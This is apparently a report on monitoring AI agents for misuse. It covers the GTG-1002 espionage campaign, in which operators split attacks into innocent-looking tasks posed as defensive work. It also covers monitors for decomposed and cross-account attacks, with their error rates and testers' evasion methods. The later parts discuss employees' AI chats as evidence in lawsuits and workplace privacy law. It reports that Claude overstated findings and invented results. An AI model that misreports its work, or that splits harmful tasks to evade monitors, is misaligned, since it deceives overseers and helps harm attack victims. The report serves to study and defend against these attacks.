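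### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more serious case of tasks that looked harmless individually. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

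The operators made each task look legitimate and claimed to be doing defensive security work. Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. The report doesn't specify which signal led to the detection or how long the operation had been running by then. At the operation's peak, the agents carried out several actions a second, though legitimate agents can be that fast too.

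Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help. Outside security researchers doubted that the operation had been so autonomous. They also complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check its claims or look for the same attackers.

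The estimate is based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but the report doesn't include the calculation. The human share depends on how it is measured. In the report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while an operator spent two to ten minutes, and for two to six hours while an operator spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be only about 3% to 5%. But people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, so their share of the important decisions was much larger.

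Some of Claude's work was also useless to the attackers. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the group delegated most of the work, but not that Claude could have run the campaign without people.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, in areas from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. It reports that every class of attacker the company investigated for cyber misuse, including individuals, now works roughly as GTG-1002 did. As a result, an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

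In one case, criminals stole keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Monitoring by account works badly here because the account belongs to an innocent company. That company loses its service if the provider bans the account, and an investigation may start with the wrong people if the provider's report misidentifies who sent the requests.

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and the company summarised each one's activity. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones more in their ability to coordinate agents and tools than in their technical skill. It has since updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users. The analysis covers only misuse that Anthropic caught, and users who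 evaded its monitoring may have behaved differently.

### Monitors that read a whole conversation

Other researchers have published more about error rates than Anthropic has. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) designed a lightweight monitor for harmful tasks that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. After each new message, a language model reads the messages so far and estimates whether together they serve a harmful goal.

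*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this monitor's prompts and several alternatives on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Within that limit, the simplest of Yueh-Han's prompts caught 94% of the divided tasks. But the limit is very generous, since a provider with a million harmless conversations a day could have 100,000 false alarms a day.

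Reading everything again at each message also takes a lot of computing. In a conversation of *n* messages, such a monitor reads

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

messages in total. For 60 messages that is 1,830, about thirty times as many as if it read each message once. Providers can reduce this by storing intermediate results, or by reading the full conversation only when a cheaper check finds something suspicious.

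Pramod and colleagues also measured whether flags came at the right time. They defined a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

By this measure the monitors did much worse. With the simplest of Yueh-Han's prompts, the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% of harmful conversations. The best monitor, which picks out relevant quotations before judging them, reached 50%. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the test data. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was taking preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

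A provider can reasonably accept more early flags from a monitor that alerts a reviewer than from one that stops the task. An early flag that only prompts a reviewer to watch the account may be more useful than one raised just before the damage, but an early flag that blocks the user may interrupt someone who would never have gone further.

Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of them, even when instructed to judge the agent's actions. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But someone investigating the principal would want to know about a refused request, since it may be the best evidence of what the principal intended.

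With prompt injection, the monitor needs to judge the agent's actions, because the planted text appears in the conversation whether or not the agent obeys it. Yueh-Han's simplest prompt, which looks for a harmful goal in the incoming text, wrongly flagged at least 86% of conversations where the agent had ignored the planted instruction. A provider relying on such flags might ban the victim of the attack. When the researchers changed that prompt to judge the agent's action, it caught 73% of the successful injections within the 10% limit. Another monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's messages, and judged each action. It caught 99.7%.

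All of these transcripts are artificial. One model wrote the agent's messages and the results of its tools, and other models marked where harm began. Two models that marked the same 40 transcripts chose exactly the same starting point in 67.5% of them.

### Monitors that connect conversations

Someone can also split a harmful project across separate conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps one record for each user across all of their conversations. Experts first list the components of each harmful project they want to detect. After every conversation, a model checks the output of Claude or another assistant against the list and records any components it contains. Components stay on the record permanently, and each counts only once. The monitor raises an alarm when a user has collected a large enough share of the components for any one project.

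For instance, if a project has five components and a user obtained two in March and two in June, the record shows four out of five, whatever else the user did in between. An investigator can see what triggered the alarm. The monitor also doesn't depend on what users say they are doing, which is easy to misrepresent. But it can only find projects the experts have listed, and a summary of customer contracts would probably not be among them.

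Isak and Dressman tested their monitor on 336 scenarios. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, while one that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of their monitor's alarms were correct, but they had balanced the test between attacks and harmless use. If exactly half the scenarios were attacks, their monitor wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, most of its alarms would be false where misuse is rare.

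*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) goes further by connecting requests from different accounts. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. Software then groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning, from any user. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

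Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among ordinary conversations. With about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. When they tuned their monitor to catch 85%, it wrongly interrupted 4.3% of harmless conversations, while a standard monitor that caught the same share interrupted 9%. Their monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

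A rate of 1.47% still means interrupting around 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. The advantage over a standard monitor also shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern because a real provider has far more of it.

Six testers with full access to the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that it could scatter related requests among several groups, and that ambiguous old examples could stay in a group and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems, but accept that a determined attacker could still get part of a task past the monitor.

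| Monitor | What it considers together | Misuse caught | Harmless use flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yueh-Han and colleagues' simplest prompt, as tested by Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | 94% | Up to 10% |
| Isak and Dressman | One user's conversations | 75% | About 4%, if half the scenarios were attacks |
| Brown and colleagues | Similar requests from all users | 66% | 1.5% |

The rows don't show which monitor is best, because each test used different attacks and different harmless material. The misuse that the first two monitors look for is also easier to piece together, since all the evidence comes from one conversation or one account.

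### What customers give up

This monitoring involves reading customers' requests, many of which contain confidential business or personal information. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance and its false alarms as an ethical question in themselves.

Sumers and colleagues reply that the summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations, and that only the Safeguards team uses the system. Because the model selects the reports that need attention, people need to read only a small part of the traffic. To discover new kinds of misuse, staff would otherwise have to read conversations that no classifier had flagged, which would be impractical at this scale and more intrusive.

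That is a good answer to the worry that the provider's employees will browse conversations, but the system still summarises the activity of people nobody suspects. An account report is also far easier to read than the conversations behind it, so it could do more damage if leaked or misused. The post doesn't say how long Anthropic keeps the reports.

Suppose the second analyst also asks Claude to compare a competitor's job offer with her current salary and to draft a resignation letter. An account report could link those requests to the summary of 400 contracts, which her employer could not do from its file logs. It could also link the same kinds of requests from an honest colleague who was changing jobs. Anthropic describes using its monitoring to enforce its rules and warn the victims of attacks, not to inform employers about their staff's plans. Informing employers would give people a strong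 reason to keep personal matters away from any assistant.

Clio offers more privacy because it removes identifying details, but the *Clio* paper acknowledges that some could survive if several safeguards fail on the same material. Suppose three safeguards each miss 5% of personal details. If their mistakes are independent, only about one detail in 8,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same unusual details, one in 20 could get through. The paper also warns that results about a group could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anybody in it. In response, Anthropic audits the protections regularly and uses newer models as they become available. *CLIOPATRA* challenges the protections more directly by treating Clio's output as a source from which an attacker could extract private information.

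Better anonymity would not solve the problem for enforcement, though, because a provider has to know which account to warn or ban.

### Security professionals who look like attackers

Security professionals who test their clients' defences make many of the same requests as attackers. The operators of the espionage campaign claimed to be such professionals, which makes it harder for real ones to be believed. Accepting that claim will let some attackers through, but a provider that ignores it will obstruct legitimate work.

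A record of honest work does not prove that a user has good intentions either. According to Anthropic, one attacker claimed to have received legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws to two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

Anthropic's broader answer is that defenders need capable models too, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. This supports letting security professionals use the model, but it doesn't help a monitor recognise them. In its report on computer use, Anthropic separated known testers from other users, so it can make allowances for people it has identified in advance. A customer could in principle supply evidence of an authorised test, such as a client's written permission with dates and a list of systems, and the monitor could then check whether the agent stayed within those limits. Like checking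 the analysts' requests against assigned work, this depends on information from outside the conversation.

The published error rates don't show how often the monitor would wrongly flag security professionals. Brown and colleagues instructed their monitor to allow ordinary defensive work but to treat the exercises in their test as forbidden. They chose this rule to make the experiment possible and say it is not a recommendation. A provider would need a separate false-alarm rate for security professionals, since an average over all harmless conversations can be low even if the monitor flags a large share of theirs.

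### Several accounts, or several providers

Isak and Dressman's monitor assumes that each person uses one account. They suggest that providers could connect accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses, which are harder to change than a username. But colleagues share many of these. If fifty salespeople use one office network and their employer pays for all their accounts, a monitor that connected accounts by network address or payment details would treat their work as one user's. It could then flag a project that no single person had carried out.

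Grouping requests by meaning does not require identifying users, and *TwinGate* (2026) proposes another monitor for traffic without user identities. It reports better results than three existing methods, one of which wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a provider needs additional evidence or controls, such as a reliable way to link identities, for robust protection without blocking many legitimate users.

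When a person uses several AI providers, no single provider can see all of that person's activity. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. Its main response is to share what it learns with the authorities and other companies. This helps others recognise an operation that someone has already discovered, but it helps less with one that no single provider has enough evidence to notice. To find those operations, providers would have to compare their customers' activity routinely, which would open each customer's confidential work to monitoring by companies the customer never chose to deal with.

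## Chat records in court and the limits on watching employees

Prosecutors and the parties to a lawsuit can demand records from employers, individuals and AI companies, so a court can bring together evidence that no single monitor holds. In autumn 2026, three American cases drew on what employees had allegedly typed into AI tools or let those tools record. No court has yet decided whether any of the three did what they are accused of. A person's own conversations can sometimes show why they wanted the data, which file logs and labels can't.

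### Planning a departure on the company's account

On 10 November Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in New York state court. Dorsia alleges that he used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a rival start-up, Rumor, and ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him (Varona, 2026, *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*).

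According to the allegations, these conversations were questions to a chatbot, not delegated work. A gateway would have recorded nothing, because a conversation about leaving a job doesn't have to involve any tools.

The warnings could help Dorsia show what the engineer knew. According to the National Law Review, liability under the main US trade-secret statutes usually depends on whether a person knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly or had a duty to protect it. Employers often rely on a confidentiality agreement to show this, but the employee may have signed it years earlier and forgotten it. A warning the engineer received about his own plan a few weeks before he left would be harder to explain away.

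But Dorsia would need evidence beyond the conversations to prove that he took its information. People ask about things they then decide not to do, and a careful employee might well ask what he may keep.

### A note-taking app in client meetings

In the second case, a firm that advises on compensation, benefits and business risk sued a former employee in federal court in Colorado. Dupont (2026) reported on 2 October that the firm accuses her of recording confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app and then taking trade secrets to a competitor.

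She allegedly delegated the recording and note-taking to the app, which had little of an agent's freedom to choose its own steps. File monitoring can miss this kind of delegation because what people say in a meeting may not exist in any company file. In that case, there is no file opening to log and no original for data loss prevention software to match.

Using an unapproved app is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, since people use these apps to avoid taking notes by hand. What she did with the recordings after she decided to leave would be more informative.

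On 24 November the former manager asked the judge to dismiss the claim that she had breached her common-law duty of loyalty, according to *Sequoia Ex-Manager Looks To Nix Claim In Trade Secret Suit* (Dupont, 2026). In deciding such a motion, a court assumes the allegations are true and considers whether they would support the claim. The ruling would therefore not establish whether she made the recordings.

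### The arrest at OpenAI

US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting oral communications.

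AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the complaint alleges the employee used a tool at work to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's own Codex. It adds that, according to prosecutors, he repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state-backed AI company, and wanted related internal material such as Slack messages. If Codex searched the company's systems to answer him, he was delegating work to it.

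CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports the allegation that a former OpenAI engineer used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, make it respond to speech and encrypt its memory card. The alleged use was limited to asking questions. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* notes that the public filing contains no evidence that an AI model designed the device independently.

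The name on an account doesn't show who was typing. Investigators say the prompts contained the unique hardware address of the device that OpenAI found, which is good evidence linking the account to the device. To link the account to the engineer, they need other evidence, such as the camera footage that allegedly shows him checking behind the television.

The prompts may not show when the plan began, either. They date from 24 to 30 September, but The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors found recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September on the engineer's computer. If both accounts are right, some meetings were recorded before the first of these prompts.

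His purpose is also in dispute. Prosecutors cite his contacts with people connected to the Saudi government, while his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. The prompts describe specifically how the recorder should work, but not what the recordings were for. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets, although one of them later told the court that his computer held trade-secret material. A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November and said that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

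OpenAI found the device during a security sweep. An alert based on his alleged searches for rooms and calendars would have been hard to design, because employees routinely look these things up.

| Alleged use of AI | Delegated work or questions | Account or tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning a move from Dorsia | Questions | Paid for by the employer |
| Recording client meetings in Colorado | Delegated recording | Not approved by the employer |
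| Finding OpenAI's rooms and meetings | Delegated search, at least in part | Provided by the employer |
| Learning to build a recorder | Questions | The engineer's wife's |

The two halves of the OpenAI case suggest that employers are more likely to have a record they can inspect of an agent searching company data than of someone planning the misuse. Someone can plan misuse on any account, but an agent can search company data only where it has access. Unfortunately, the planning is usually better evidence of purpose.

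### From a plan to a legal claim

Even strong evidence against an employee may not support a claim against the new employer. The AI company xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI engineers and executives moved there in 2025. Two of them had allegedly taken source code and other confidential material. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. xAI had to show what OpenAI itself had done. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that under California law, possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation, however likely the person is to use it in a new job.

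By June, xAI's case depended on a recruiting presentation in which one engineer had allegedly disclosed its methods. The judge dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend it, partly because OpenAI had at most received the information passively. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026).

Suppose the second of our two analysts joins a competitor in California. Her transcript shows that she received 400 customers' prices, but she was entitled to read those contracts. A later request to send the summary to her private address would be much more useful evidence for her old employer. The National Law Review describes a similar example, in which an executive emails secret code to a personal account, as likely acquisition by improper means. To succeed against the competitor, the employer would also need evidence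 that the competitor had acquired, disclosed or used the prices.

### Heppner and conversations about legal trouble

People also ask chatbots for legal advice, which is in effect what the Dorsia engineer allegedly did. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for litigation. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled on 17 February 2026 that neither protected documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool, even though he later shared them with his lawyer.

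Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim* (2026) explains that the privilege ruling was based partly on the tool's privacy policy, which let the provider collect and use what people typed and so weakened any reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The judge rejected work-product protection for different reasons, mainly because the defendant had made the documents on his own initiative, not at his lawyer's direction.

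Lawyers differ on how far the ruling goes. According to the National Law Review, the ruling means that entering confidential information into a public AI system is a disclosure that waives privilege. That reading seems too broad, because the privacy policy was only one of several factors and the documents had never been privileged. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle what happens when a lawyer directs a client to use an AI tool or when a company's contract with the provider guarantees confidentiality.

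*Heppner* decides whether a particular legal protection keeps evidence out of a case, so it doesn't give employers a right to read anyone's chats either. Most of the alleged conversations in the three cases would have had no such protection anyway, because questions like how to encrypt a memory card are not requests for a lawyer's advice.

In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a woman without a lawyer claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she had developed in its public tool. The court dismissed her trade-secret claim because she had shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential, which was inconsistent with reasonable efforts to protect them. Mondaq warns that one employee's use of a personal AI account could undermine an employer's trade-secret claim in the same way. In a case like the one in Colorado, the employer could reply that it had prohibited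 such apps. One employee's breach of that rule doesn't show that the company failed to protect its secrets, although a failure to enforce the rule might.

### Company accounts and personal accounts

An employer can often inspect an account it controls without going to court. Anthropic's Compliance API and Microsoft's eDiscovery are both partly designed for this. Employment and privacy law still apply. New York, where Dorsia filed its suit, requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. If an employee buys an individual subscription, the employer may have no administrator access to the conversations, even if it reimburses the cost.

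An employer usually needs the owner's consent or legal process to get records from a personal account. In a lawsuit, it can request the employee's prompts, the outputs and the terms of the account, and a court can order the employee to produce them. Criminal investigators can seek a warrant. The records may no longer exist by the time they are sought, so Mondaq recommends covering AI records in litigation holds, which are instructions to preserve evidence. A relative's account may also contain private questions from someone who has nothing to do with the dispute.

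Software that decrypts web traffic on a work computer may capture an employee's conversation with a chatbot on her personal account. Her employer could then read the conversation, but doing so may be unlawful.

### The Bărbulescu judgment

Many security chiefs in the Trellix survey complained that privacy rules make misuse harder to detect, but the rules also protect the far larger number of people who have done nothing wrong. The leading European case began in 2007, when a Romanian company dismissed a sales engineer for using a work messaging account for personal messages. The company had banned personal use of its equipment and had recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied any personal use, it produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée and his brother.

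Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that they had failed to protect his right to respect for his private life and correspondence. The judgment doesn't ban monitoring. It lists what national courts should examine:

- whether the employer told the employee beforehand that it might monitor communications, and how
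- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- what legitimate reason it had, with a stronger reason needed for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- what safeguards there were, especially against reading content without prior notice

The second, third and fourth points cover necessity and proportionality. Monitoring is necessary if it serves a legitimate purpose that the employer could not achieve with less intrusion. It is proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion. A general rule against personal use did not satisfy the notice requirement, because the engineer had not learned in advance that his employer might read his messages.

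The UK Information Commissioner's Office applies similar principles in *Employment practices and data protection: monitoring workers* (2023). It says employers should have a clear purpose, tell workers about the monitoring and choose the least intrusive means. They must assess the impact before any monitoring likely to put workers' rights at high risk. The regulator also warns that consent is rarely a sound legal basis, because workers may not feel free to refuse.

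In *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), the EU's data-protection authorities favor preventing misuse over detecting it. If software flags an email as a possible data leak, they recommend warning the sender before it goes out, so that she can cancel it. An employer could give the same warning when an agent is about to share a file. Limits on bulk requests would also prevent some misuse without anyone reading a prompt.

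### Three ways to keep prompts

The case for storing every prompt is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. If an employer discovers a leak months after an agent's bulk request for data, the original instruction may be the only evidence of the request's purpose. Stored prompts can also protect an innocent employee whose agent opened pay data while summarising sales, because she could show that she had asked only about sales.

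However, employees also tell these tools about their health, their pay and their disputes with managers. An employer would struggle to defend storing all of this indefinitely, for everyone, as the least intrusive method. Employers might also be tempted to search a complete archive for new purposes, such as finding departing employees who had asked a chatbot what they could take with them. Few departing employees take data, so such a search, like Purview's resignation trigger, could flag mostly innocent people. Vague prompts would be even harder to judge, given how often raters in the die-roll experiments disagreed with the people who wrote the instructions.

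Metadata-only logs record the account, the time, the agent and the files it read or shared, but not the conversation. This is less intrusive and often enough, for example to find out who received contract 0117. Metadata can still reveal private matters, for example through a file name like "grievance against my manager". In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that a college had interfered with an employee's private life by secretly monitoring her phone, email and internet use, even without reading her messages. Metadata also can't show whether the principal requested an action or the agent chose it, which could leave the innocent employee in the pay-data example without a defence.

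The third option is to open prompts only after an alert. This fits the *Bărbulescu* factors best, because the company has a specific reason, reads a limited amount and can restrict who sees it. With delegation identifiers, it could open the one request behind the alert without opening the rest of that month's conversations. But the prompts must already be stored when the alert comes, so this option doesn't limit what the company collects. It would also miss a conversation like the one Dorsia alleges, unless something else caused an alert.

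The accuracy of the alerts determines how much privacy people lose. The monitor in the earlier example checks 50,000 tasks a day with a 1% false-alarm rate, so staff would open the prompts behind about 500 legitimate tasks a day, or 125,000 over 250 working days. At a 0.01% rate, the yearly total would be about 1,250. A company that can't lower its false-alarm rate should require more evidence than a single alert before anyone reads a prompt.

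For most companies, the third option with a short retention period seems the best compromise. They could keep metadata for longer and preserve particular prompts once an inquiry begins. Some instructions will be gone when a leak comes to light months later. A company with unusually sensitive data may have good reason to keep prompts longer, but it should do so only for the staff and systems involved. Employees should know the rules beforehand, and a second person from outside the security team should approve each opening of stored prompts.

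None of these options would separate the two analysts, whose prompts are the same. Reading them would only cost both women some privacy.

### Whistleblowers and union members

Some legitimate work looks like data theft, and the employer may not want it done. Suppose an accountant suspects that her manager is approving false invoices. She asks an agent to collect two years of payment records for one supplier and sends the result to a lawyer. A monitor would detect an unusual bulk request followed by a transfer outside the company. If the alert goes to the manager, he learns of her suspicions before any authority does.

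US trade-secret law gives people immunity from liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, as The National Law Review notes. But the immunity doesn't stop a monitoring system from identifying the employee, and colleagues who know that the company stores every prompt may decide not to investigate suspected violations at all.

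Union activity carries a similar risk. Employees might ask an assistant to draft a leaflet or compare pay across a department. US labour law protects most private-sector employees who organise or discuss their pay, and data-protection law in the UK and the EU gives extra protection to information about union membership. A monitor that raises people's scores for complaints or unusual interest in pay data could pick out organisers, even if its rules don't include the word "union" and nobody intended it.

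Employers can reduce these risks by sending alerts to reviewers outside the employee's chain of management and telling those reviewers to stop reading if a prompt concerns a protected activity. They can also give employees an unmonitored way to report wrongdoing. A thief could claim to be a whistleblower, but reviewers can check that claim by looking at where the data went, since the law may protect an employee who sends invoices to a lawyer but doesn't protect one who sends customer prices to a competitor.
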